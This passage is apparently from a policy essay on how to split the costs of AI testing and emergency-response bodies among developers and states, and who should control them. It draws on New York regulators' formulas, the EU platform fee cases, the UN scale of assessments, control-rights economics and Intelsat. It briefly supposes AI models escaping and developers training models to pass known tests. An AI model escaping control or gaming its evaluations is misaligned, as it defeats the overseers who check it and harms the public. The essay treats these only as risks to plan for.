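Incident records are probably the worst basis for dividing the bill. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. If each report raised a developer's bill, its lawyers would have another reason to conclude that it didn't yet have enough facts. A legislature could weaken this incentive by charging only for incidents that outsiders discover first.

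Bank regulators have long charged banks based on assessed risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, or FDIC, which protects depositors when American banks fail, once sorted banks into a nine-cell grid by three levels of capital, which absorbs a bank's losses, and three groups of examiners' ratings. From 2007 the agency used the same two criteria to put established small banks into four risk categories, each with its own rates, according to vLex's *Assessments*, a copy of a later rule proposal. The examiners rated each bank's management as well as its finances, which is closer to judging a developer's safety practices than counting computing operations is.

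The FDIC could check its categories against many bank failures, but AI assessors have no comparable record of catastrophes. A levy could still rely partly on rough categories. Suppose officials charge the three developers in proportion to revenue, but count C's revenue one and a half times because assessors put C in the riskiest category. A would pay $8.46 million, B $25.38 million and C $76.15 million. These charges are close to the Shapley value, and officials can calculate them without pricing each developer's needs.

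### New York's existing formulas

Other statutes are more specific than New York's AI law about what "pro rata" means. California's *Student Loan Servicing Act* (2022), for example, ties each company's share to its loan-servicing activities in the state. But New York's Department of Financial Services, which will send out the bills under the AI law, already charges three other industries for its work, and those formulas suggest how it might divide the AI costs.

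Under the section of New York's Financial Services Law reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department*, insurers contribute to the Department of Financial Services' operating expenses in proportion to the premiums they received on New York business in the previous calendar year. For banks and cryptocurrency companies, the department's superintendent chooses whatever proportions seem "just and reasonable". The department may not charge one industry for work that benefits only another.

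*Definitions*, in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, sets out the two-part bank formula. Each bank pays for the average number of hours examiners spend on institutions of similar size and type, plus a share of the remaining costs based on a financial measure, such as total assets for deposit-taking banks. Because the hours are an average, a badly run bank that takes up twice the usual time does not pay twice as much. Billing AI developers this way would avoid penalizing those who call the regulator often, but would not reward careful developers.

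For cryptocurrency companies, the department splits the cost of routine supervision by size. Half depends on the value of customer assets a company holds, and half on its number of transactions. Under each measure, New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Virtual Currency Licensee Assessments* assigns 5% of the supervisory hours to small companies as a group, 15% to medium ones and 30% to large ones. Companies in the same tier split its hours equally. All companies split the remaining costs, mainly for examinations, equally.

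If A, B and C were small, medium and large under both measures, they would bear 10%, 30% and 60% of the supervisory cost. If the whole bill were for supervision, they would pay $11 million, $33 million and $66 million, the same as under revenue shares. But if half of the $110 million went to examinations, which are charged equally, they would pay $23.83 million, $34.83 million and $51.33 million, and A would again pay more than it would alone. The combined charge to A and B fails the stand-alone test once the equally charged part exceeds about a fifth of the bill.

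Fixed tiers can also make a smaller company bear more than a larger one. If there were one medium company and ten large ones, the medium company would bear 15% of the hours under each measure, and each large company only 3%. With perhaps ten frontier developers to charge, New York could easily run into this problem, so a continuous scale would be safer.

The department adopted the cryptocurrency formula in April 2023 after public comment. It declined to include an appeals process, though companies can still challenge its administrative decisions in court, according to Perkins Coie's *NYDFS Implements Virtual Currency Assessments Rule* (2023). For all three industries, it normally collects the estimated annual charge in four equal installments, starting shortly before the fiscal year begins, and settles the difference once it knows its actual costs. That timing would suit a response team,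 which has to pay salaries before anyone can calculate the final bill.

### The EU's fee on very large platforms

The European Union has a more detailed formula, and companies have been fighting it in court since 2024. The Digital Services Act gives the European Commission the job of supervising online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies pay for this work through an annual fee. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out the calculation:

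1. The Commission estimates what supervision will cost next year, adjusting for any earlier surplus or deficit.
2. It divides the cost among the services, according to their average monthly users in the EU and the number of days in the year for which each one counts as very large.
3. It caps each company's total fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous financial year.
4. It moves whatever the cap has removed onto the companies still below their own caps, and repeats this until it has allocated the whole cost.

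The cap protects companies that cannot afford the fee, but it can make the others pay far more than their share. Suppose the $110 million bill is split by revenue and C makes a loss. C's $66 million share then moves to A and B, which would owe $27.5 million and $82.5 million if their profits were high enough. C, the developer with the greatest needs, would pay nothing, and A and B would both pay more than it would cost to serve themselves.

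Snap, the owner of Snapchat, confirmed that it would pay nothing when the first platform fees were charged under the EU's Digital Services Act, BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported. Meta complained that loss-making companies could escape the charge even if they had more users or created more work for regulators, according to Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA*. The problem could be worse for AI, because a developer can have large sales and still lose money while it buys chips and builds data centres. Capping a levy at 0.05% of profits also limits how much it can raise. To cover IFP's $84 million testing centre, the payers would need combined profits of at least $168 billion.

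This formula will soon apply to an AI developer, OpenAI. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and ChatGPT must comply with the stricter rules by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). OpenAI's first fee will probably come in 2027, but it will owe nothing if it reports a loss for the previous year, however many people use ChatGPT. The fee pays for supervising online services, not for preparing for AI catastrophes.

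Counting users has caused as much trouble as counting profits. Respondents to the European Commission's consultation on its draft rules warned that companies might count users in different ways and questioned the use of profit, according to the Commission's *Detailed methodologies and procedures regarding the supervisory fees charged by the Commission*. For the 2023 fee, the Commission set aside the companies' own figures and estimated every service's users with data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. It attached its method to the decision it sent each company, and Meta and TikTok sued.

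In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the court accepted that the Commission could use one method to count every service's users. The fee depends on each service's size relative to the others, and the Commission had good reason to doubt that the companies' own counts were consistent. But the Commission wrongly set the method in individual fee decisions. EU law required a delegated act, a form of general rule on which the Commission must consult national experts and to which the European Parliament and the Council can object. The judges considered the user count too important a part of the fee to bypass those checks.

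The companies did not get their money back, because the court kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after its judgments become final so that the Commission could adopt the method properly. The court reasoned that immediate refunds could have left the Commission without the means to do its supervisory work. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release on both cases, reports that the court found no error in the obligation to pay. But Tar and Newman (2025) point out in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* that the rulings leave open whether relying on outside data is fair.

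The Commission appealed in November 2025, and companies kept suing over later fees. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act* records the appeal in the Meta case. By March 2026, eleven cases were pending, including both appeals. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that the newest challenges dispute the user counts and the use of a whole corporate group's profits to set the cap.

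Even so, every company paid on time when the European Commission charged €54.8 million in 2025 for the following year's work, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The Commission has had more trouble predicting its costs. In 2025 it spent €15.7 million (about 27%) less than forecast, partly because it hired staff later than planned. It will account for that surplus when it estimates its 2027 costs.

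Like this system, an AI levy could collect money a year ahead and keep collecting it during lawsuits. But it should not leave the method of measurement to individual bills. New York's law is vulnerable to a similar complaint, since "pro rata" is even less specific than the EU rules applied to Meta. A formal regulation that names the base and explains how to count it, like the one for cryptocurrency companies, would leave developers less to argue about.

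### Dividing the bill among states

If governments pay for an international facility, they could divide the bill by the United Nations scale of assessments, which nearly all of them already accept. The United Nations uses the scale to divide its regular budget and revises it every three years. When Russia unexpectedly demanded a vote on the scale for 2025 to 2027, 151 delegations voted for it and 5 against.

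The scale starts from each country's national income, averaged over periods of three and six years and reduced for countries with heavy debts, as the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* explains. Countries whose income per person is below the world average get a further discount, equal to 80% of the percentage gap. A country at half the world average, for example, has its counted income cut by 40%. The UN General Assembly's *Resolution 79/249* sets a minimum share of 0.001% for every member, a maximum of 0.01% for the least developed countries, and a maximum of 22% for all others.

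On a $110 million bill, the UN floor would be $1,100, the maximum for the least developed countries $11,000 and the ceiling $24.2 million. Brazil, with a rate of 1.411%, would pay about $1.55 million. These amounts are based on ability to pay, not on who creates the danger. If American developers accounted for 70% of the need, the United States would owe $77 million under a charge based on contribution, but the UN ceiling would limit its charge to $24.2 million. Even if China also paid the maximum, the two countries would cover at most 44% of the bill. At least $61.6 million would come from countries with few or no frontier developers.

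A smaller group of states could adapt the scale. The Convention on Biological Diversity (2025) lists contributions for a treaty with fewer members than the UN, and the remaining members' rates rise to make up the total. Brazil's, for example, rises from 1.411% to 2.164%. But a club of three or four countries with frontier developers would need a different rule, because even four members paying the 22% maximum would cover only 88% of the costs.

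States could also charge for wealth and for danger separately. For peacekeeping, the United Nations uses a second scale, built on its regular one, in which the permanent members of the Security Council pay extra to cover discounts for poorer countries. An AI facility could similarly divide half of its costs by the regular UN scale and half by where the developers who need it are based. If the United States had 70% of the need and a 22% share on the UN scale, it would pay $50.6 million. Brazil, if it had no frontier developers, would pay about $780,000. The United States could then use a domestic levy to recover the $38.5 million charged for its developers' need.

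## Should paying bring a right to decide?

A developer that pays $82 million of a $110 million bill, as C would under the Shapley value, will probably want some control over how testers and responders spend the money. It could ask for anything from a copy of the accounts to a veto. Roughly from weakest to strongest, the options are:

| Right | What a developer could do with it | What could go wrong |
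|---|---|---|
| Seeing the accounts | Check where its money went | Very little, if security details stay secret |
| Being consulted | Point out a flawed test before anyone runs it | It learns enough to train a model to pass |
| Approving the budget | Refuse to pay for waste | It refuses to pay for a team it dislikes |
| Appointing staff | Bring in people who understand frontier models | It picks friendly examiners |
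| Choosing the tests | Direct attention to new dangers | It steers testers away from its own weak points |
| Starting an emergency response | Raise the alarm hours before outsiders could | It calls out the team over a trivial fault |
| Vetoing | Stop a harmful mistake | It stops the response to its own escaped model |

A call for "industry representation" could refer to any of these, and a good argument for one right may not support the next.

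### What payers can reasonably ask for

Companies can fairly demand a voice in the rules for a levy they have to pay. Meta and TikTok successfully challenged the EU's platform fee decisions in court without needing a seat on the body that spends the money. Citizens likewise consent to income tax through their representatives but don't choose which suspects the police investigate.

Some philosophers hold that everyone subject to a law should have a vote on it. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find problems with even the most credible account of what being subject to a law means. At most, the principle gives the people behind a company a say over the law that creates the levy, but not over which of the company's models the testers examine.

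Payers also have a reason to prevent waste. Under the Shapley value, C would bear the full cost of any overspending on containment engineers, so it would probably read the accounts more closely than most taxpayers. This is a reason to have published accounts, an outside audit and perhaps a legal ceiling on the charge. Letting payers approve the budget is riskier, because they may save money at other people's expense. A developer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe with or without a response team, like the one in the earlier example, would save money by closing the team.

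Developers' technical knowledge is a good reason to consult them. They know which safety measures they tried and abandoned, and testers who never ask will waste time on badly designed tests. But testers can get this knowledge by asking, without letting developers choose the tests.

Developers should probably be able to start an emergency response, because they will often be the first to know that a model has escaped. Suppose a false alarm costs $2 million and a response to a real escape prevents $1 billion in damage. Answering every alarm is then worthwhile if more than one in 500 is real. It therefore makes sense to let many parties start a response and to prevent any company involved from blocking it.

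### Why payment should not buy control

The companies that pay for testing may also be the ones being tested. If five developers voted on next year's tests, they might all prefer to leave out a test that could delay their products. They might also agree to have a smaller rival tested more harshly.

Those in the most danger may have no money to contribute. If votes depended on payment, a rural hospital that could not pay would have no vote, even if an attack on its systems could kill its patients.

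Some of these powers also belong to the state. An order to cut off a company's servers is an exercise of legal authority, and democracies don't give people extra votes for paying more tax. Even if developers could buy a veto over testing, the price would be far too low. If five developers funded a full US testing centre, each would pay about $17 million a year, a small amount for a company whose next release is worth billions.

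Narrow vetoes are easier to defend. *When Should Control Be Shared?* examines a common arrangement in which company managers keep broad powers and other stakeholders can veto only specific kinds of decision. This encourages managers to consider the stakeholders' interests, while limiting the stakeholders' power to block good proposals for selfish reasons. A testing institute could let payers veto charges above a legal ceiling, or the publication of trade secrets irrelevant to safety, but not the tests themselves.

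### Donors can leave

New York can bar a developer that refuses to pay its charge, so the state doesn't have to offer anything in return. But a donor can keep its money, fund only one kind of test, or stop giving next year, so an institute that relies on donations has to keep its donors willing to give.

Fairness and bargaining power therefore favor different payers. The levy payer has the better claim to a hearing because it had no choice about paying, but the donor is more likely to get what it wants. The donor also has some power even without a seat, because it can stop giving. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's *Democracy and Proportionality* counts a right of exit as a form of power, alongside votes and vetoes.

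An institute that needs voluntary money may still have to offer donors something. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) discusses a similar problem in business. An investor in a coal mine may worry that the manager will take a huge salary or cling to the job. Votes protect the investor, but they also let the investor override the manager's good ideas. One solution is to make control depend on how well the company performs. Many venture capital contracts give the investor full control if a start-up does badly and return most of it to the founder if the company does very well.

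Donors to a testing institute could similarly have no role in normal years, but gain the right to freeze further payments if an outside auditor finds that staff misused the money. The trigger would have to be financial, because donors who could freeze payments over a test result they disliked would in effect have a veto.

### Who should have control if the aim is good work?

Economists have also studied control as a way to encourage effort. In Hart's main example, an owner builds a power plant next to a coal mine and signs a long contract with the mine's owner for coal. They can't list every impurity that may later matter. Ten years later the plant needs low-ash coal, but the contract lets the mine supply cheaper, high-ash coal. Buying coal elsewhere is expensive, so the mine's owner can demand a high price for the low-ash coal.

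A plant owner who foresees this may build somewhere less convenient. Buying the mine solves the problem, because the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. But the mine's manager then becomes an employee who needs permission to try new ideas and may lose some of the gains from them, so control should go to the side whose investment matters most.

Suppose a developer could spend $20 million fitting out a test laboratory that would save it $30 million on product testing and benefit nobody else. If a public agency controls the laboratory, it can lock the developer out once the money is spent, and the two might settle by splitting the $30 million. The developer would then get back only $15 million, so it wouldn't invest. If the developer has control, it gains $10 million. Under Hart's theory, the developer should therefore have control, provided the agency contributes nothing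 important.

This argument does not apply to levy payments. Hart notes that the problem can be overcome when a contract can specify the investment in advance. A law can do the same for a levy by setting the exact amount. Control could matter for contributions that are harder to specify, such as how candidly a developer's engineers explain a model's weaknesses.

#### When both sides benefit

When an investment produces a public good, control may belong with someone other than the payer. Besley and Ghatak, in *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, imagine a school that only the government can improve, at a cost of 2. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to a charity that cares about the pupils. They show that the charity should own the school, even though the government does all the investing.

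The same reasoning applies if we put a developer in the government's place and a public agency in the charity's. Suppose the developer's engineers can build an excellent test for $20 million, which is worth $10 million to the developer and $50 million to the public:

| | Developer has control | Agency has control |
|---|---|---|
| If they fall out after the developer has done its work | The developer finishes the test for its own benefit, and the public gets $50m of value for free | The agency can't finish the test alone, so neither side gets anything |
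| What they agree instead | The agency pays nothing | They split the $60m of value equally, so the agency pays the developer $20m |
| Developer's net result | $10m − $20m = −$10m | $30m − $20m = $10m |
| Does the developer build the test? | No | Yes |

The agency's payment could take the form of a discount on the developer's levy. Besley and Ghatak's general result is that control of a public good should go to whoever values it most, regardless of who invests more. This supports public control of a developer-funded testing institute, but only under several assumptions:

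- The two sides can't write an enforceable contract about the quality of the work.
- Both benefit from the finished test, whether or not they took part.
- They can bargain afterwards and pay each other.
- The agency can't simply hand control to the developer after a quarrel. If it could, it would get the $50 million of value for free, and the developer would again refuse to invest.
- Both want the test to succeed.

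*Optimal Ownership of Public Goods Reconsidered* finds that the result holds under a different bargaining rule. The result is less secure when bargaining is difficult, and *Government versus private ownership of public goods* shows that the best owner then also depends on technology. *Nature of Human Capital, Technology and Ownership of Public Goods* (Halonen-Akatwijuka, 2010) finds that valuations alone no longer determine the best owner if one side is indispensable. Developers may be indispensable, since only they can open an unreleased model to testers.

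#### When the benefit is partly private

Few test results are purely public or purely private. Francesconi and Muthoo (2006), in *Control Rights in Public-Private Partnerships*, cover the cases in between. Let α be the share of the benefit that a party loses if the other has control and they fall out. It is 0 for a pure public good and 1 for a pure private one. Let *v* be the good's value to the public divided by its value to the developer, and let β be the share of the return on the developer's work that survives if the developer stops cooperating. If only the developer invests and the public values the good more, the developer should have control when

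α > (*v* − 1)(1 − β) ÷ (*v* + β)

In the example, *v* is 5, and if half of the return on the developer's work would survive, the threshold is about 0.36. The agency should therefore control an institute that publishes nearly everything, but the developer should control one whose results mostly help whoever runs it. Secrecy makes test results a more private good, so the administration's decision to stop CAISI from publishing its assessments weakens this argument for public control. Publishing the assessments would be a better remedy than giving developers control of the centre.

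The pattern changes if both sides make contributions of similar importance:

- If the good is almost entirely public, the side that values it more should have control.
- If the good is mostly private, they should share control, with the larger share going to the side that values it less.
- In between, the side that values it less should have sole control. The other side would invest anyway, so control does more good as encouragement for the reluctant one.

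Francesconi and Muthoo also consider giving each side a veto. This works best when the good is nearly public and the side that values it less makes by far the more important contribution. An institute that publishes its results but depends on developers for access to their models seems to fit these conditions, so the theory could be taken to support a developer's veto.

But these models assume that a successful project harms neither side, and an honest test can harm a developer. Suppose a test is worth $50 million to the agency, but its likely result would delay a release and cost the developer $200 million. With a veto, the developer would stop the test. Without one, it could gain by offering the agency $100 million to drop it. That would be an efficient bargain in the model, but it would also be a bribe, because the agency is the developer's examiner. Besley and Ghatak do consider disagreements,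 such as whether a school that both sides want should be religious or secular, and find that control by whoever values the project most may then no longer be best.

Equal bargaining power is another doubtful assumption when one side is a frontier developer and the other is an office with about $10 million a year. *Control rights in complex partnerships revisited* (Takasago, 2019) shows that unequal power may reverse Francesconi and Muthoo's conclusions.

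*Control Rights in Complex Partnerships*, a later paper by Francesconi and Muthoo, considers one investor and several outside groups. If the good is nearly public and the investor values it less than the groups do on average, control should go to the group that could do least with the investor's work alone, even if another group cares more. The paper also considers parties that can't pay each other. A poor hospital, for example, can't pay a developer to give up control, so the two may keep a worse arrangement unless the gains from changing it are large.

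### Who has a right to a say?

A hospital that contributes nothing to a testing institute may still have a moral claim to influence it. Three principles lead to different conclusions about who should decide.

Olson (1969), in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"*, argued that the people who benefit from a public service should be the ones who pay for it and decide on it. A town will probably buy too little fire protection if the brigade it pays for also protects its neighbours, and it will ask for too much if the whole country pays for a brigade that serves only the town. Switzerland has had a version of this rule in Article 43a of its constitution since 2008 (Swiss Confederation, 1999). Under the article, the public body that benefits from a service bears its costs, and the body that bears the costs may decide on the nature of the service.

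A levy on those who create a risk deliberately separates payment from benefit. Developers pay, while hospitals and the public get most of the protection, so the second half of the Swiss rule alone doesn't justify letting developers decide. Fiscal equivalence works better for taxpayers, who pay for a national testing institute, benefit from it and elect the legislators who oversee it. It serves poor countries badly if they need protection from an escaped model but can't pay for it.

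Under the all-affected principle, people should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects their interests. The hospital's patients would therefore have a say whether or not they paid. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin concludes that the principle would give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything. A decision about whether to test AI models for their ability to help make pathogens could affect anyone on Earth. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one, but that it leaves the principle unable to determine who belongs in the electorate, which was its original purpose.

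Goodin's fallback is to limit what each government may do to outsiders, with help from international law. *Defining the demos* also favours limiting what a group may do, rather than giving a vote to everyone it affects. Under this approach, an American testing institute could be legally required to warn foreign hospitals about a dangerous model without giving them a vote on the institute's budget.

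Brighouse and Fleurbaey would instead distribute power in proportion to people's stakes. People with no stake in a decision get no say, even if they feel strongly about it. A donor in no danger from AI would therefore have no claim to a vote, however much it gave. Suppose an institute must choose between a reliability test that three developers want and a pathogen test that a hospital network wants. If each developer has a stake of 2 and the network has a stake of 10, the reliability test wins by three to one when votes are equal, but the pathogen test wins by ten to six when votes are weighted by stake.

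The hard part of allocating votes by stake is measuring the stakes. Suppose delaying a model's release for testing would cost the developer's million shareholders $1 billion, or $1,000 each, while releasing it untested would raise each American's chance of dying by one in a million. At the official value of $10 million a life, that risk amounts to $10 per person, or about $3.4 billion for the population. Each shareholder would get 100 times as many votes as an ordinary member of the public, but the public would outvote the shareholders by more than three to one.

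Brighouse and Fleurbaey would reject this dollar count because they measure stakes by human flourishing, and losing $1,000 may hardly affect a rich shareholder's life. They would also adjust each person's vote for how well off that person is. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, prefer to weight votes only by how much a decision affects each person. They argue that this wouldn't let the rich dominate, since a small community's way of life can matter more than a billionaire's investment. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people. They leave open whether a decision must actually affect someone or whether a possible effect is enough, which matters a great deal for rare catastrophes.

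| Principle | Developer paying a levy | Taxpayer | Exposed hospital that pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal equivalence | A say over services that mainly benefit it | A say, through elected representatives, over what taxes fund | A say only if it also pays |
| All-affected principle | A say for its owners and staff | A say | A say for its patients and staff |
| Power in proportion to stakes | A large say over its trade secrets, a small one over which dangers to test for | A small say if only money is at stake | A large say where patients' lives are at risk |

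None of the three principles gives a developer a larger say just because it paid a larger levy. Giving people a say in proportion to their stake in a decision seems the best fit for a testing institute, because stakes can vary from one decision to the next. Nobody could calculate each person's stake, but the principle supports giving hospitals and other exposed groups a formal role in setting test priorities, and consulting developers about protecting their code.

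### What OpenAI proposes

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that representative government, not private companies acting alone, should decide how society manages the risks of frontier AI. It also says that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI innovation.

Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would ultimately decide whether to release their models. CAISI, a public body, would test the most capable models before release, once it has enough expertise and capacity. It could recommend safety measures, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". Developers would have to publish the findings and how they responded. OpenAI's concern about relying on a single gatekeeper is reasonable, since an agency can be slow or mistaken. Still, a company could publish an alarming result, explain why it disagrees and release the model anyway.

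OpenAI also wants a legal deadline for each test. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI wants Congress to fund CAISI, so the amount it appropriated would help determine how many models were released before CAISI had finished testing them.

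## What happened where funders had votes, and where they had none?

Outside AI, companies and governments have set up shared institutions both with and without votes for funders. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, weighted its members' votes by how much they used and invested in the system. The Marine Well Containment Company, which oil companies founded after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, gives each member an equal vote. Companies also pay into the international funds that compensate victims of tanker spills and into the Single Resolution Fund, the European Union's reserve for dealing with failing banks, but they have no vote in either.

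Of the four, only the well containment company exists mainly to be ready for an emergency. Intelsat was a business, the oil funds pay compensation, and the bank fund is a pool of money. But all four had to divide costs among parties with different interests and decide who would control the money raised.

| | Intelsat (1973 rules) | Marine Well Containment Company | Oil pollution funds | Single Resolution Fund |
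|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Governments or their telecoms companies | Oil companies | Companies that receive oil by sea | Banks |
| On what base | Share of satellite use | Share of costs for members, fees for others | Tonnes of oil received | A target of 1% of protected deposits, split among banks |
| Who decides | A board with votes weighted by use | A board of members with equal votes | Member governments | A public board |
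| Did the money arrive? | Members invested and earned a return | Over $1bn by July 2011 | 98% of what the funds could bill | Over €81bn by the end of 2025 |
| Main trouble | Customers left for rival systems | Patchy government inspection at first | Governments that file no oil reports | Lawsuits over the calculation |

### Votes that followed use

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite system alone. It wanted partners because a shared system would be a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and because other countries would have to build or permit the ground stations, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.

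Intelsat began in 1964 under interim agreements between the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Votes were allocated by expected use, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1%. Newcomers could take up to 17% of the votes, reducing every founder's share in proportion, but Forethought puts the American minimum at 50.5%. (These figures are slightly inconsistent, since 83% of 60.1% is 49.9%. A starting share of about 61% would fit.) The United States, which had the most votes, also supplied the system's manager, the American company COMSAT, until 1979.

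The allies still had some protection. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 points. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points between them, so some Europeans had to agree. For decisions about satellites, budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 extra points if the members had not agreed within 60 days. The allies also got a promise to renegotiate the terms later, when they expected the American lead to be smaller.

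Intelsat's permanent rules took effect in 1973. Under its Operating Agreement, a member that accounted for 10% of satellite use had to supply 10% of the capital. Intelsat recalculated the shares every March, with a minimum of 0.05%. Members also paid usage charges, which covered running costs, repaid their capital and gave them a return close to market interest rates. Late payers owed interest, and the board had to impose sanctions on anyone three months behind on usage charges.

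*Article IX*, a copy of the board's rules on the website of Japan's space agency, JAXA, sets out how investment turned into votes. No governor could cast more than 40% of the total, and the other governors split any excess equally. If the United States had 52% of the use, it would supply 52% of the capital but cast 40% of the votes. If there were 20 other governors, each would gain 0.6 percentage points, more than doubling the vote of a governor who started with 0.5%.

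If the board could not agree unanimously, it could pass a substantive decision in two ways. The decision needed approval from either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, regardless of their votes. A member with 40% of the votes could always block the first route, because the others had only 60%. To block the second, it needed three other governors to oppose the decision too. The cap and the headcount rule therefore left the largest investor in a strong position but unable to veto decisions alone.

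Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, as its founders wanted, and held a near-monopoly for over a decade. It then lost customers to domestic and regional satellites, and finally to fibre-optic cables. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and under its rules against price discrimination it had to make the same cuts in poor countries, where it could otherwise have charged far more. Rich members lost interest, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Weighted voting probably didn't cause this decline, but it gave a majority of votes to the members with the most alternatives to Intelsat.

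Governments still had interests to protect after the sale. In 2007, the members of ITSO, the intergovernmental body that remained, amended their treaty to protect orbital positions and radio frequencies that they considered a common heritage, according to ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)*.

### Why a vote share is not a power share

Suppose three funders supply 50%, 30% and 20% of a budget and receive votes in the same proportions. Motions need more than half of the votes. The largest funder can't pass a motion alone, but it can block any motion, so its power is greater than its 50% share.

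Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure this in 1954. Like the Shapley value, it considers every order in which the parties could join, in this case a coalition of voters. In each order, exactly one funder turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A funder's score on the Shapley-Shubik index is the share of orders in which it does so:

| Order of joining | Who tips the result if more than 50% is needed | Who tips it if 75% is needed |
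|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 50, 20, 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 30, 50, 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 30, 20, 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20, 50, 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 20, 30, 50 | 50 | 50 |

With a simple majority, the largest funder has 67% of the voting power and the other two have 17% each, even though the smallest pays a third less than the middle one. With a 75% threshold, the two largest funders have 50% each, and the smallest has none because its vote can never change a result, even though it pays a fifth of the bill.

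This example shows that high thresholds can hurt small members, even though people often propose them to protect those members. The change is also abrupt, since the smallest funder can help the largest one win at a threshold of 70% but not at 71%.

Intelsat's interim rules produced the same two patterns. If the European countries voted as a bloc, as they had negotiated, and Canada, Japan and Australia formed another, then the United States and Europe each had half of the power over the budget for the first 60 days of a dispute, and the other bloc had none. After 60 days, the United States had 67% and each bloc had 17%, so Europe lost two-thirds of its power while keeping all its votes.

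The index treats every order as equally likely, although real voters have regular allies and can make trades. It measures what the rules allow rather than who usually gets their way. Forethought notes that Intelsat's members made most of their early decisions unanimously, but members who know they would lose a vote may agree without one.

### Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The United States would found the project with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's permission to train very large models of their own.

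Equity would determine each country's share of the votes. Companies could buy equity but could not vote. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models on their own would receive 10%, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages.

Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as whether to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

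The United States would control every ordinary decision, and the other founders would pay for their 15% without ever being able to change a result. The United States could also block any major decision, because the other founders together would have only 48% of the votes. To pass one, it would need another 14.7 percentage points and the support of five of the other eight founders, so any four of them could stop it.

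But the draft treaty in the paper's appendix leaves out the founders' separate approval and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The United States could then pass a major decision with votes from newcomers, even if all eight of the other founders objected. It might also be able to decide alone. Until the project sold the 23%, or if companies bought all of it, only 77% of the equity would carry votes. If the two-thirds rule counted only those votes, the American 52% would be 67.5% of the total, just over the threshold. A real treaty would have to define the total from which the two-thirds is calculated.

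The plan adds other safeguards to the votes. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. These measures might restrain the United States more than its partners' votes would, because a government intent on breaking the rules could ignore a vote.

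Forethought's paper presents the plan as work in progress that is "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and only tentatively favours an international project. The main concerns it raises are that such a project would be unusual, could make slow and poor decisions, and might concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. It also concedes that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any international control.

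Forethought is also cautious in the earlier paper, and does not claim that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN, the European physics laboratory, or the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Military uses matter more for AGI than they did for communications satellites, and private companies lead AGI development. The United States also depends more on its allies, particularly for Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. That dependence could win the allies better terms but slow negotiations.

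The United States offered to renegotiate Intelsat's terms because it wanted control early, while the important technical choices were still open. If its lead in AI were growing, it would have less reason to give up votes later, which weakens the case for expecting a similar bargain. Forethought concentrates on Intelsat's early years, so its evidence is better on how to start such a project than on how to keep members in it.

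### Oil companies that share a response system

The Deepwater Horizon well leaked for 87 days before responders sealed it with a capping stack, a set of valves that closes a well after a blowout. Few such devices existed at the time, according to GAO's *Interior Has Strengthened Its Oversight of Subsea Well Containment* (2012). Six days after the leak stopped, ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell and ConocoPhillips promised to build a system that would be ready for the next leak.

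An interim version was ready within seven months. By July 2011 the Marine Well Containment Company had ten members, "each with an equal share and an equal vote", and they had invested more than $1 billion, its chief executive reported (Massey (2011), in *Marine Well Containment Company*). Members pay for development and running costs pro rata, according to a 2010 presentation about the planned company on Louisiana State University's website. If pro rata means in line with their equal shares, each member paid a tenth and had a tenth of the votes. Equal votes give members equal power at any voting threshold, so none could end up like the funder in the earlier example, which paid a fifth and had no power.

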